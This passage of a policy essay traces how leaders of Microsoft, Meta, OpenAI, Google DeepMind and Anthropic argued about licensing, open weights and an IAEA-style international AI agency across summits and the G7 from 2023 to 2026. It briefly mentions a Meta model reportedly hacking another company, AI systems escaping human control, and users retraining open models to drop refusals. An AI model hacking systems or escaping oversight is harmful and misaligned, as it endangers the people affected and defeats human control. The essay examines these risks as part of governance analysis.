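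In an essay at the start of 2025 on America's opportunity in AI, Smith warned the United States against slowing its companies with heavy-handed regulation, and urged the government to help them sell AI abroad before China won those customers. In May he testified alongside Altman to the Senate's commerce committee, and said the contest with China would depend mainly on whose technology the rest of the world adopted.

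Smith also objected to a Biden administration rule that would have capped exports of advanced chips to many countries. He argued that the caps gave about 120 countries reason to doubt they could rely on American suppliers. Smith and Dario Amodei both wanted to keep the most advanced chips out of China and preserve the American lead. Amodei wanted to preserve that lead through chip controls, whereas Smith hoped to do so by selling to as many friendly countries as possible, which suited Microsoft's business of renting out computing power.

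From 2023, Microsoft held that national governments should license models and data centres, and that international arrangements should connect their decisions. Smith's ICAO-style agencies were a possible addition to this system. Microsoft had never proposed an international inspectorate, so it did not abandon one in 2025. Smith's interest in foreign markets also predated 2025, since mutual recognition would also have made it easier for Microsoft to sell abroad.

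Smith's position changed mainly on national regulation. In 2023 he wanted companies to get a licence before they trained or deployed a highly capable model, and in 2025 his priority was to keep regulation from slowing them down. Some light rules would be compatible with both positions, but licensing would be hard to reconcile with the later one. The change also matters for international cooperation, because countries can recognise each other's safety approvals only if their governments issue them.

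In 2026 Nadella praised Hassabis's plan for an American standards body. The plan fits Microsoft's layered view well, and its compulsory stage would bring back something close to the pre-release approval Smith asked for in 2023. In November 2026 Microsoft signed the Paris call for AI safety and security.

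## Why did Meta reject nuclear-style oversight?

While Microsoft was calling for licensing in 2023, Meta was releasing its Llama models for free, and its leaders were arguing that fears about AI were premature. They rejected the comparison with nuclear weapons outright, but they did not mention an AI counterpart to the IAEA by name in any of their best-known statements. Their opposition to one is therefore an inference, though a fairly safe one, from what they said about nuclear weapons, new institutions and the regulation of research.

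Meta's Yann LeCun did support some international cooperation. He asked the UN Security Council for it in 2024, but he wanted governments to help build AI together and had no interest in having them send inspectors.

### "Complete hyperbole"

In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2 with open weights, so almost anyone could download the numbers the model had learned in training. Dame Wendy Hall, co-chair of the British government's AI review, compared this to giving people a template for a nuclear bomb. Nick Clegg called her claim "complete hyperbole", according to The Irish Times' *Talk of AI dangers has ‘run ahead of the technology’* (2023). He said most warnings of existential risk were about models that did not exist yet, and the models Meta was releasing were in many ways "quite stupid".

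Clegg came closest to discussing an international agency that autumn, around the time of Britain's AI safety summit. DailyAI reported that he warned against creating "hand-waving new institutions" and powers to limit AI before the technology had emerged. He also likened the alarm to earlier moral panics over video games and the bicycle (Hogg, 2023, *Meta exec and former U.K. Deputy Prime Minister compares AI fears*).

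Meta's Nick Clegg objected to acting too early. OpenAI's founders could have accepted part of his objection, since their proposed agency would have exempted every model on sale in 2023. But they wanted to start planning for stronger systems, while Clegg thought institutions designed in advance would restrict the wrong things.

LeCun objected more broadly to regulating AI research and development, which he told the Financial Times in October 2023 was "incredibly counterproductive". He said the companies asking for it wanted regulatory capture, as PYMNTS's *Meta Science Chief Says AI Still Has Much to Learn* recounts. Later that month he accused Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei of fear-mongering and lobbying. He said a small number of companies would control AI if they succeeded, according to Tech Newsday's *Meta’s chief AI scientist says fear-mongering could do more harm than good*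 (2023).

At a conference in Cannes in February 2024, LeCun called the nuclear analogy "ridiculous", saying that nuclear weapons are designed to wipe out cities while AI is meant to make people smarter. *AI vs. Nuclear Weapons* (Wodecki, 2024) reports that he objected to regulating research but not products and deployments.

The agency OpenAI proposed in 2023 would regulate both sides of that distinction, since its power to restrict deployment concerns products and a yearly cap on capability would limit research. But the distinction doesn't settle how to treat Llama, because publishing a model's weights both shares research and deploys a product.

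### Jet airliners in 1925

LeCun's best-known argument compares AI with aviation. He told the Financial Times that regulating leading AI models now would be like regulating jet airlines in 1925, before the jet was invented, according to a copy of the interview in Today in the Markets. He thought the debate on existential risk was premature until somebody had a design for a system that could learn as well as a cat. In earlier remarks quoted by 21st Century Chronicle, he said that nobody in 1930 could have explained how to make a turbojet safe, but that engineers eventually made jets extremely reliable.

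The history of aviation only partly supports LeCun's argument. The US Congress passed its first major aviation safety law in 1926, and officials began certifying propeller aircraft. They did not write rules for jets that did not yet exist, which is LeCun's point. But when jet airliners arrived in the 1950s, regulators already existed and could ground them. Britain withdrew the certificate of the Comet, the first jet airliner, in 1954 after two broke up in flight. Engineers made jets safe partly by studying the wreckage while the remaining Comets stayed on the ground.

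Events have also weakened the claim that regulation was premature. *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) reports that one of Meta's models had hacked another company by August 2026.

### Why inspectors cannot control open weights

Nobody can withdraw a model from use once its weights are public. The IAEA's method depends on a declared inventory of nuclear material, but there is no such inventory of a published model's copies. In December 2024, LeCun said that people had downloaded Llama models 650 million times since mid-2023 and published 85,000 models derived from them, according to the record of the UN Security Council's *9821st meeting* (2024). The download figure doesn't show how many copies exist, because one person may download a model many times and another may pass a single copy to friends.

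Users can also train their copies further until the model no longer refuses dangerous requests, and the developer may never find out. If an agency discovered a serious danger a month after release, it could tell the developer to stop distributing the model, but it could not recall the copies already on other people's computers.

Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023), an early critique of OpenAI's proposal, argued that IAEA-style safeguards would fail because AI is intangible and so hard to contain, especially as open-source models spread. It favored a body like the US Food and Drug Administration, with staged launches, audits and risk assessments. Another early critic, Stewart (2023), also thought nuclear governance a poor fit in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*.

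These criticisms leave two places where control could still work. An agency could test a model before release, while the developer holds the only copies, and forbid publication if it failed. Or it could monitor the chips needed to train the model. Either approach would still let developers release the weights of models that pass, but they could no longer publish whatever they liked.

Meta's leaders accepted the need for testing but left release decisions to the developer. Clegg said the company had 350 people "stress-testing" its models. LeCun told the Security Council that large models used as the basis for other applications must be rigorously tested, but he did not ask for an outside body that could stop their release.

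His answer to fears of misuse helps the case for monitoring chips. He told Wired in December 2023 that terrorists who wanted to exploit open-source AI would need money, talent and 2,000 advanced chips "somewhere that nobody can detect", Business Insider reported. This is reassuring only if somebody is looking for the chips. His argument also applies better to building a powerful model than to using an existing one, since Meta prepared a version of its largest 2024 Llama model that could run on a single server.

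### Zuckerberg's case for openness

In a letter released with Llama 3.1 on 23 July 2024, Mark Zuckerberg argued that closing American models would not keep them from China. China was good at espionage, he wrote, and a model's weights fit on a thumb drive. If American companies closed their models, universities and small companies in friendly countries would lose access, but China would probably still get them. Two days later, Sam Altman called for an American-led coalition to stay ahead of authoritarian states. Zuckerberg also wanted America and its allies to lead, but he did not think closed models would achieve that.

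If Zuckerberg was right about espionage, an inspectorate would have trouble controlling even closed models. Still, publishing a model makes it available to everybody, not just to one government capable of stealing it. Zuckerberg argued in the letter that governments and large institutions could keep criminals in check by running the same models with more computing power.

The argument that defenders with more computing power can stop attackers with less works best in cybersecurity, where a defender can use a model to find a weakness and repair it before an attacker exploits it. It is less convincing for biological weapons, because a government with a thousand times as many chips as a terrorist still has to make a vaccine and get it to people.

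Openness suited Meta commercially, as Zuckerberg admitted in the letter. Meta did not rely on selling access to its models, so it lost little by giving them away, and it did not want to depend on a competitor's technology. LeCun may have been right to accuse the other laboratories of regulatory capture, but licensing would have hurt Meta more than companies that already kept their weights secret.

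### Cooperation to build a shared model

LeCun's speech to the Security Council in December 2024 is the best evidence that Meta's leaders were not against every international project. He said many governments would find it unacceptable for a handful of companies to control what their citizens read and see through AI. He therefore asked for two kinds of cooperation:

- Countries would collect cultural material in all languages, provide supercomputers in several regions, and work out how to train one free, open model across them.
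- They would also unify their regulations so that nothing hindered the development and deployment of open-source models.

The shared model resembles CERN, since countries would pool expensive equipment and publish the results. An international agreement on regulation would be unlike anything OpenAI or Hassabis had proposed, because it would aim to limit what governments could restrict. LeCun told the Council there was no evidence that current AI posed any existential risk. He expected machines to surpass human intelligence, probably over the next decade or two, but to remain under human control.

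In 2026, after leaving Meta, he revived the idea at a UN open-source event and acknowledged that his earlier appeal had not got very far. Belshaw (2026) published a transcript in *On the importance of Open Source AI*.

Clegg's last major statement on open models at Meta focused more on national competition. In November 2024 the company made Llama available to American defence and security agencies, and he wrote that it was in the democratic world's interest for American open models to do better than China's.

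### New people and closed models

Joel Kaplan succeeded Clegg, a former British deputy prime minister, in January 2025. Kaplan, a Republican who had worked in George W. Bush's White House, treated foreign regulation mainly as a burden on American companies. In February 2025 he said Meta would take complaints about unfair treatment by the European Union to the Trump administration, and in July he announced that the company would not sign the EU's code of practice for AI models.

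Zuckerberg was meanwhile becoming less certain about openness. On 30 July 2025 he published a letter on "personal superintelligence" in which he promised everyone a very capable AI of their own, as Field reported for The Verge. He had presented openness as the safer choice a year earlier, but he now wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. LeCun, the company's most committed advocate of open research, left at the end of 2025 to found a start-up. When Meta introduced Muse Spark, the successor to Llama, in April 2026, it did not release the weights.

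An inspector could examine a closed Muse model before release, and Meta could withdraw it afterwards. The best technical objection to nuclear-style control therefore no longer applied to Meta's leading models. Meta still opposed binding outside control, so open weights can't have been its only reason.

### The memo of August 2026

In July 2026, after Hassabis, Altman and Amodei had published their plans for regulation, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that Zuckerberg was working on his own memo. On 10 August he published a long essay, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. It is probably the memo Axios reported on, although neither Axios nor Zuckerberg appears to have confirmed this.

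Zuckerberg did not propose an international body. He argued that safety comes from a balance of power among many people and companies with capable AI, and that the worst danger is a single superintelligence controlled by a few. In his example, one person with a superhuman ability to hack could break into almost any system, but defenders would use the same ability to secure everything if everyone had it. On this view, an agency that restricts access would make the world more dangerous, however well intentioned.

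On biological and chemical weapons, Zuckerberg called for humility and said that companies should change their strategy if harmful cases began to appear. A company could do that with a closed model, but it cannot take back weights it has published. This is a weak point in his position if he is wrong, because he promised in the same essay that Meta would soon resume releasing some open models.

He did accept several forms of oversight:

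- Laboratories would give the US government checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training, so that officials could find and fix weaknesses in critical systems.
- Meta's independent directors would approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether each model met them. He thought an industry-wide version would help too.
- The United States would maintain export controls on chips, which he said had slowed foreign laboratories.

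The government would receive the checkpoints earlier than it would receive finished models under Hassabis's plan. But officials would have no fixed review period and no stated power to block the model. A half-trained model also may not yet have the abilities that make the final one dangerous. The directors could block the model, although Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes that elect them.

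His support for export controls also shows that he thought governments could control AI through hardware. He wanted them to use that control to preserve an American lead and did not suggest using it to verify an agreement. He warned that delaying American releases by even a month could put the lead at risk.

A week later, Zuckerberg raised his doubts about a national regulator in a call with Donald Trump. A White House official said he opposed the FINRA-style body that Hassabis had inspired, according to Mint's *Mark Zuckerberg voice concern over proposed FINRA-style AI watchdog*, citing Politico. Another person briefed on the call said he had not asked Trump to drop the plan, only to appoint people who favoured light regulation. The administration's other option was a voluntary ratings scheme like Hollywood's, according to *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* (Constantin,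 2026). Both options were national and would have been industry-run, so his caution evidently extended well beyond nuclear-style inspection.

### Each company at its own pace

On 12 September, Amodei called for a coordinated slowdown. Zuckerberg replied on X a few days later that each company should set its own pace because it had a duty and good reasons to train its models safely. He added that companies faced "significant liability" for harm, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026), an Associated Press report. He said Meta had delayed its Muse agent for several months over safety and security without asking anyone else to go first.

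The delay shows that a company can slow down alone. But Meta was widely thought to be behind OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so its example is weak evidence of whether a leading company would give up its position. Liability is also a poor deterrent against the largest disasters, because the damage could exceed what a company could pay.

In his August essay, Zuckerberg explained why companies might not slow down on their own. He wrote that even a two-month lead was "incredibly valuable", and that a laboratory that did not devote substantial computing power to self-improving AI "will inherently fall behind". In September he asked companies to commit most of their computing power to serving people instead of racing towards self-improving AI, but he did not say how Meta would know whether its rivals had done so.

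Later that month Meta signed the White House's voluntary accord on AI. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman who represents part of Silicon Valley, claimed that Zuckerberg had drafted and circulated it, and complained that it had no penalties or timeline.

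## What did the executives say and sign at the AI summits?

Between November 2023 and February 2026, governments held four international summits on AI, at Bletchley Park, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. None of the five companies' leaders asked for an international agency in their published statements from the first three summits, although the governments that would have to create one were there. Sam Altman raised the idea at the fourth, in New Delhi.

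### Bletchley Park: national governments as testers

Britain hosted the first summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Altman, Demis Hassabis, Dario Amodei, Brad Smith and Nick Clegg attended. Twenty-eight countries, including China, signed a declaration acknowledging AI's risks. Coulter and Sandle (2023), in *AI summit a start but global agreement a distant hope*, reported that a global plan for overseeing the technology was still "a long way off".

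The companies, ten countries and the European Union endorsed a separate agreement that someone other than the developer should test frontier models before and after release. The agreement was not legally binding and China did not join it, according to Information Age's *Bletchley Park AI summit takeaways*. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, said companies should not "mark their own homework".

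Under the agreement in the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), each government would ensure that models developed in its own country were tested. It would share the results with countries where the model would be deployed, if it could do so safely. American officials would therefore oversee the testing of most frontier models, and other countries would depend on what those officials chose to share. International organisations appear only in a footnote, which counts them as "governments" when they act within their legal powers, presumably to include the European Union.

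Developers could also easily ignore the agreement. By late April 2024, three of four major developers that had agreed to testing before release had not yet given Britain's new AI Safety Institute access to their models, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. If a state keeps out IAEA inspectors, the agency's board can at least report it to the Security Council, but Britain had no comparable way to put pressure on a developer.

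In the UK government's announcement, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, all five executives welcomed the British institute. Altman expected it to advance the science of measuring risks, and Hassabis wanted governments, industry and civil society to develop tests together. Smith promised to support close collaboration among governments. Clegg, who had warned that week against inventing institutions too early, said it was vital to find ways to assess even "the potential risks from technology that does not yet exist".

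None of them mentioned an international agency. Hassabis had suggested three international bodies to the Guardian only the week before. His silence doesn't show that he had changed his mind, because a press release about a British institute is an odd place to ask for a different institution.

In *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*, Amodei (2023) compared AI development to a car industry in which any new car might suddenly gain a dangerous power, such as firing rockets. Developers can predict that their models will improve, but not when a particular ability will appear. Anthropic therefore tested its models at regular intervals during training and wrote if-then rules for responding to the results. If a model showed a certain dangerous capability, the company would not deploy it or train more powerful models until it had specified safeguards in place.

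The rules sorted models into levels. Anthropic placed its models of the time at level 2, meaning they carried ordinary risks but could not yet contribute much to a catastrophe. A model would reach level 3 when it could give someone practical help in making biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. The company would then have to protect the model's files from theft by criminals and ensure that the public version never gave such help, even when experts tried to extract it. Level 4 would add the danger of systems escaping human control, but Anthropic had not yet defined it precisely.

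Amodei called such policies a "prototype" for regulation, not a substitute for it. He hoped governments would take the best parts of each company's policy and turn them into systems of testing and auditing. This would move rules from companies to national governments, much as OpenAI's founders had suggested in May, but Amodei did not include their final stage, an international agency.

Participants did discuss some drastic measures. One roundtable even considered a pause in some frontier development, according to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) lists eight more ambitious topics for later summits, including requiring developers to prove a model safe before release, letting governments test models early in training, and setting common international safety standards. An international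 inspectorate is not on the list. This is better evidence than the press release that nobody pushed for one, although the summary covers only the main themes and does not name the speakers.

Governments at the summit did take up one of Hassabis's three comparisons, the IPCC. They agreed to support a report on the state of AI science, led by the Canadian researcher Yoshua Bengio, with advice from experts nominated by countries. Sunak said the IPCC had inspired the idea, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023). But unlike the IPCC, Bengio's group was not permanent and governments would not approve its findings, so they could disown the findings more easily.

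### Seoul: thresholds written by the companies

Britain and South Korea hosted the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024, partly online. Sixteen companies, including all five discussed here, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. One of the sixteen was Zhipu.ai of China, whereas the Bletchley testing agreement had no Chinese participants. Four more companies joined in February 2025. According to MLex (2025), they were Nvidia, Magic and two more Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.ai.

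The commitments are voluntary. The text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) contains eight duties. Each company promised to:

- assess the risks of its frontier models before deployment and, where appropriate, before and during training;
- set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, and monitor how close its models are to them;
- explain how its safeguards will keep risks below those thresholds;
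- decide in advance what to do if a model reaches one, and in the extreme case not develop or deploy the model at all;
- keep improving its ability to do all of this;
- assign people and money to the work;
- report publicly on its progress, and give home governments more of the details that it keeps from the public;
- explain what part outsiders play in checking its models and its compliance.

Each company would also publish a safety framework by the Paris summit, with its thresholds for severe risks.

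These thresholds differ from the ones an outside inspector would apply because each company sets its own. Suppose one company sets its limit at a model that helps a beginner make a known pathogen, and another sets it at a model that helps an expert design a new one. The second company can release a model that the first would have to hold back, and both will have kept their promise. An inspectorate would apply the same limit to both. It would also have no product to sell, whereas a company that has spent heavily on training a model chooses the test and judges whether the model passes.

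A company can also move its own threshold. The Seoul text lets signatories change their approach if they publicly explain why. Anthropic published its policy in September 2023 and had reached version 3.4 by July 2026, according to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Semafor reported that in February 2026 the company dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. A country under IAEA safeguards cannot revise the rules in this way just because a rival is catching up.

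There was still a good case for letting companies set limits first, because in 2024 nobody outside them knew enough about frontier models to set sensible ones. Published frameworks also let outsiders compare companies' limits. The signatories agreed that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", which rules out the vaguest promises.

One clause could have given an international authority influence over the companies' thresholds. It calls for thresholds to align with any relevant international agreements that a company's home government has joined, so companies would have been expected to adopt any limit set in such an agreement. Ministers at Seoul agreed to work on shared thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, but the Paris declaration nine months later contained none.

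All five companies published frameworks. Anthropic and OpenAI published theirs in 2023, Google DeepMind a few days before the Seoul summit, and Meta and Microsoft in February 2025, just before the Paris summit. By December 2025, 12 companies had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the 12 were American and none of the three Chinese signatories was among them, so the companies that published frameworks were a much less international group than those that signed the commitments.

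In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, policy executives spoke for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic instead of their chief executives, while Smith and Clegg again represented Microsoft and Meta. None of them mentioned an agency. Tom Lue of Google DeepMind praised "focused international Safety Summits". Clegg did not seem to be asking for another institution, since he hoped for "continued streamlining of international initiatives".

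In OpenAI's statement, Anna Makanju, its vice-president of global affairs, said the company would keep collaborating with other laboratories and governments. Altman still supported an international agency and had said so on the *All-In* podcast that month, but OpenAI did not use the summit to promote one.

Some outside experts quoted in the press release wanted more than the voluntary commitments. Bengio said governments would have to add other regulatory measures. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, called for international agreement on the "red lines" that developers must not cross without adequate safeguards. Her proposal addresses the main weakness of the Seoul commitments, because internationally agreed red lines would be the same for every company.

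### Paris: two kinds of missed opportunity

France's AI Action Summit, held on 10 and 11 February 2025, put more weight on investment and innovation. J. D. Vance, the new American vice-president, said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry. The United States and Britain refused to sign the final declaration, although it contained no enforceable commitments.

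Companies did not sign a successor to the Seoul commitments. The Paris declaration was for governments and international organisations, and 57 of them signed it, according to *The Paris AI Summit* by Tasioulas, Cofone and Green. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* reported that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, had urged countries not to sign because it found the text vague and unambitious.

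Amodei called the summit a "missed opportunity" in a statement published by Anthropic. He thought AI might amount to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly by 2030. He wanted the next summit to prioritize keeping democracies ahead in AI and addressing its security risks and its effects on jobs and the economy.

On security, Amodei noted that more than 16 companies had by then promised to follow safety plans. He wanted governments to enforce the transparency of those plans and to help measure dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control, partly through outside evaluators. Governments would do this "for developers building in their countries". He was therefore asking national governments to enforce what companies had promised at Seoul, and he did not propose an international body to check those governments.

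His first priority, keeping democracies ahead, would have been hard to pursue at a summit like the one in Paris, which China attended. China signed the declaration there, but it would hardly have signed one with that aim. Allies could discuss how to stay ahead of China among themselves, but a meeting that includes China is more useful for discussing dangers that both sides want to avoid.

Tasioulas and his co-authors, writing from Oxford, also used the phrase "missed opportunity", but they disagreed with Amodei about the summit's main change of direction. They welcomed its move away from Bletchley Park's focus on existential threats, whereas he wanted more attention to catastrophic risks. An agency's founders would have to settle this disagreement before deciding what its inspectors should look for.

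Hassabis was more concerned about how countries could agree at all. In Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards*, he said the more AI became a race, the harder it would be to keep AI safe. He insisted any rules must be international, because "otherwise you'll get nations competing". But he saw less international cooperation than before, and pointed to climate change as a bad sign.

Together, the two remarks suggest that countries need common rules to stop them from racing, but that the race makes each of them less willing to accept rules. An international agency might help, since a country that can check on its rivals has less reason to fear that they are cheating. Sixteen months earlier, Hassabis had proposed a series of institutions, the last of which would carry out inspections. In Paris, according to Axios, he had no specific plan beyond involving governments, companies, academics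 and civil society.

He also described a danger that neither the Bletchley agreement nor the Seoul commitments dealt with well. He said that Google supported open-source AI, but that open-source models raise the question of how to stop "bad actors" from using a general-purpose technology for harm. Even if a company kept every promise it made at Seoul, somebody could still retrain its published model to do harm.

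Altman instead argued, in an article for Le Monde just before the summit, that if Europe wanted growth and jobs, it had to let its innovators and developers get on with their work. This was much closer to Vance's message than to what Altman had said around the world in 2023. Because the article was an appeal to European regulators, it is weaker evidence of his views on an agency for superintelligence.

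### New Delhi: Altman brings back the IAEA

India hosted the fourth summit in February 2026. On 19 February, Altman, Amodei, Google's chief executive Sundar Pichai and Meta's chief AI officer Alexandr Wang posed for a photograph with Indian prime minister Narendra Modi. In his speech that day, Altman said that early versions of true superintelligence might be only a couple of years away. He added that by the end of 2028, more of the world's intellectual capacity might be inside data centres than outside them.

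Sam Altman raised the idea of an international agency in almost the last sentence of his keynote, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Keynote-Sam Altman* (2026). He said that the world obviously and urgently needed regulation or safeguards, then added that "we expect the world may need something like the IAEA" to coordinate AI internationally, and especially to respond rapidly when circumstances change.

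Some coverage made Altman's position sound firmer than it was. Outlook India's headline was that he had called for a global AI regulator. AFP's *OpenAI's Altman says world 'urgently' needs AI regulation* (2026) presented an IAEA-like body as one possible way to coordinate the regulation he considered urgent. In the transcript, Altman describes regulation and safeguards in general as urgent, but says only that the world "may need" such an agency. His wording is about as cautious as that of OpenAI's 2023 post.

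But Altman's 2026 timetable makes the caution harder to justify. President Eisenhower proposed an international atomic agency in December 1953, and the IAEA was established in July 1957, more than three and a half years later. If governments had taken up Altman's suggestion immediately and moved at the same speed, the AI agency would have opened in autumn 2029. Most of the world's intellectual capacity would be in data centres by then, if his forecast is right.

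He also chose an odd model for a rapid response, given how long the IAEA's board took to refer Iran to the Security Council the second time. The agency is faster with accidents, because its emergency centre passes on warnings and arranges help under treaties that governments adopted after Chernobyl. A similar AI body could be valuable if, say, a model began to spread across computer networks in several countries. It would need contacts and technical experts more than inspectors, and Altman did not mention inspection in the speech.

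Altman spent the rest of his speech warning against concentrated power, saying that centralising AI in one company or country "could lead to ruin". He preferred to share control and accept that some things would go wrong, so that one thing could not go "mega wrong". An international agency could prevent any one company or country from dominating AI, but it would itself be a powerful central authority, particularly if it could decide which models anyone may release. Altman did not say how much power the agency should have.

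His example of a danger was an open-source biological model that helps people create new pathogens. He proposed "resilience" in response, meaning that society as a whole would prepare its defences. This makes sense for models that anybody can copy, but it gives an international agency a smaller job than the one he had in mind in 2023. The agency might, for instance, coordinate vaccines and warnings instead of stopping the model's release.

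Hassabis, who had called for worldwide minimum standards in Davos the month before, was also in New Delhi. He told the BBC that the industry needed smart regulation aimed at the real risks. Amodei talked about AI systems acting on their own, misuse by individuals and governments, and job losses. He said India had a central role in dealing with both the risks and the opportunities. Neither is known to have joined Altman's call in New Delhi for an agency.

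The day after Altman's speech, Michael Kratsios, who led the US delegation, said that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. More than 80 countries, this time including the United States, endorsed a non-binding final declaration. The frontier companies also made new voluntary commitments on publishing aggregated data about how people use AI and on testing models in more languages. These were less demanding than the Seoul commitments, under which a company might have to abandon a model.

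Contrary to the usual account, talk of an agency at the summits rose slightly between 2023 and 2026. The rise consists of one cautious sentence from an executive who had already made the proposal elsewhere, so it is weak evidence about the industry as a whole. No text that the companies signed or endorsed at any of the four summits calls for an agency. Altman and Hassabis could suggest one in a speech or interview without anyone else's consent, but a joint text needed wording that rival companies and their host governments would all accept.

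## What have the executives asked of world leaders at the G7 and the United Nations?

Since 2023, AI executives have also taken requests to the UN Security Council and the G7, where officials can make commitments for their governments. They asked for common testing standards, international reporting of serious incidents, and a forum led by the United States. The executives later signed texts that contain much less than they had asked for.

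### Clark's request in 2023

The UN Security Council held its first meeting on the risks of AI on 18 July 2023, two months after OpenAI's founders called for an international authority. Jack Clark of Anthropic was the only speaker from a leading AI company. He told the Council that governments could not leave the development of AI to a few competing companies. He also said nobody had a reliable way to test what a powerful model could do, and he asked governments to build that ability. He expected rules to fail if they began as grand ideas without good measurements to support them.

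Clark did not propose an agency, but the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, welcomed calls from some governments for a new UN body inspired by the IAEA, the International Civil Aviation Organization or the IPCC. Clark's point about measurement is a fair objection to a body modelled on the IAEA, since inspectors need reliable tests.

China said that AI should not become a "runaway horse", and the United States warned against using it to censor or repress people, according to a Reuters report in The Times of Israel, *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*. The Council made no decision.

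### Lunch at Évian

On 17 June 2026, the last day of the G7 summit at Évian-les-Bains, AI executives joined the heads of government for a closed lunch that lasted several hours. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis attended, as did Alexandr Wang of Meta and the heads of several smaller companies. The published guest lists don't include anyone from Microsoft.

Altman was the first executive to speak, an OpenAI official told reporters. He asked for "an international forum for discussion that establishes globally accepted standards for testing", according to PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026). The forum would also analyse AI's capabilities and risks, and give countries a place to cooperate. He published a fuller version of the proposal in the Financial Times two weeks later.

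Hassabis wanted a US-led standards body that would "ideally" work closely with other democracies. Amodei asked for cooperation on access to frontier models and on trade in chips and critical components, and wanted China excluded. He also proposed joint work on cyberattacks, bioterrorism and intelligence.

The three men had asked for rather different things, although reporters described their proposals as a common call for a US-led coalition. Hassabis described an American institution with foreign partners, while Amodei described an alliance that would control the supply of technology. Altman's "globally accepted" standards would need China's consent, or at least its acquiescence. Yet Chris Lehane, OpenAI's global affairs chief, told reporters afterwards that the forum was for "the different democratic countries". Meanwhile, China was setting up its own World AI Cooperation Organization. Twenty-nine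 countries signed the founding agreement in July, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry et al., 2026).

Lehane, the OpenAI official, also said that countries and businesses had been "coalescing" around the forum. Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026) reported him saying that Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, had compared it to the Financial Stability Board, which Carney once chaired. The comparison suggests a body with modest powers, because the Board's decisions do not legally bind its members. These accounts of the leaders' enthusiasm come largely from OpenAI, which was promoting the idea.

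The lunch produced no binding outcome, according to *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026). The G7 leaders adopted nine declarations at the summit, including one on protecting children online. But Tanner and colleagues found that none mentioned the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7's reporting scheme for AI developers, which officials had updated the month before.

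Many of the leaders were more immediately worried about access to American AI, because Washington had cut off foreign access to Anthropic's newest models days earlier. The G7 leaders discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to advanced American AI, according to The Indian Express' *AI industry leaders at G7 Summit call for US-led coalition*. Emmanuel Macron, the French president, said nobody would pay for American models that might be shut off at any moment. Lehane hoped that common standards would help to secure that access. A government could accept common standards in return for access without wanting an inspectorate.

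### Who would enforce the forum's standards?

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, advised the G7 to accept the executives' offer but change it. In Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026), he argued that the companies mainly wanted to avoid different rules in every country. He considered this a legitimate concern, but thought purely technical standards would solve the companies' problem while letting governments appear to act.

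Wheeler wanted governments and civil society to help write the standards. He also wanted the standards to cover how AI companies treat competitors and customers, for instance whether application developers can get the computing power they need. He insisted that the standards be enforced, since a standard that companies may ignore is "only a suggestion".

His examples were the Financial Action Task Force's blacklist and the Basel Committee's bank rules, which national regulators enforce. Altman's forum could similarly punish a country by withholding advanced models. But only the US government could discipline an American laboratory, so Wheeler's plan depends on Washington as much as Altman's does.

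Altman's Financial Times article, published the same day as Wheeler's piece, partly met the other objection by including government representatives in the forum. It also included independent technical experts, but they are not the same as civil society groups, which might represent workers or consumers. The drawback of Wheeler's broader agenda is that governments that agree on testing whether models can help with biological weapons may disagree for years about competition policy, and it would be a pity if the testing had to wait.

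Brad Smith of Microsoft, Clark of Anthropic and James Manyika of Google did join a new international body, the AI for Good Global Commission, which the UN's telecommunications agency launched in July. It has about 44 members, including several heads of state. Its priority is the 2.2 billion people who are still offline, so it is not a substitute for an agency that oversees frontier models.

### The employees' letter

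On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They used "automated AI development" to mean the stage at which AI systems do much of the research that produces better AI systems. The number of signatories soon passed 1,200.

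The signatories argued that competition prevents any company or country from slowing down alone, and that the world has no means of slowing down together. They wanted the option to slow down in case capabilities began to advance faster than people's ability to understand or control them, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

The employees also did not propose an agency or describe the tools. A technical tool might confirm what a data centre is computing without exposing the company's secrets. A governance tool might be an agreement on who may order a slowdown and when it ends. OpenAI's founders proposed an institution in 2023 and said little about its methods, whereas the employees began with the methods, much as Clark, one of the signatories, had at the Security Council.

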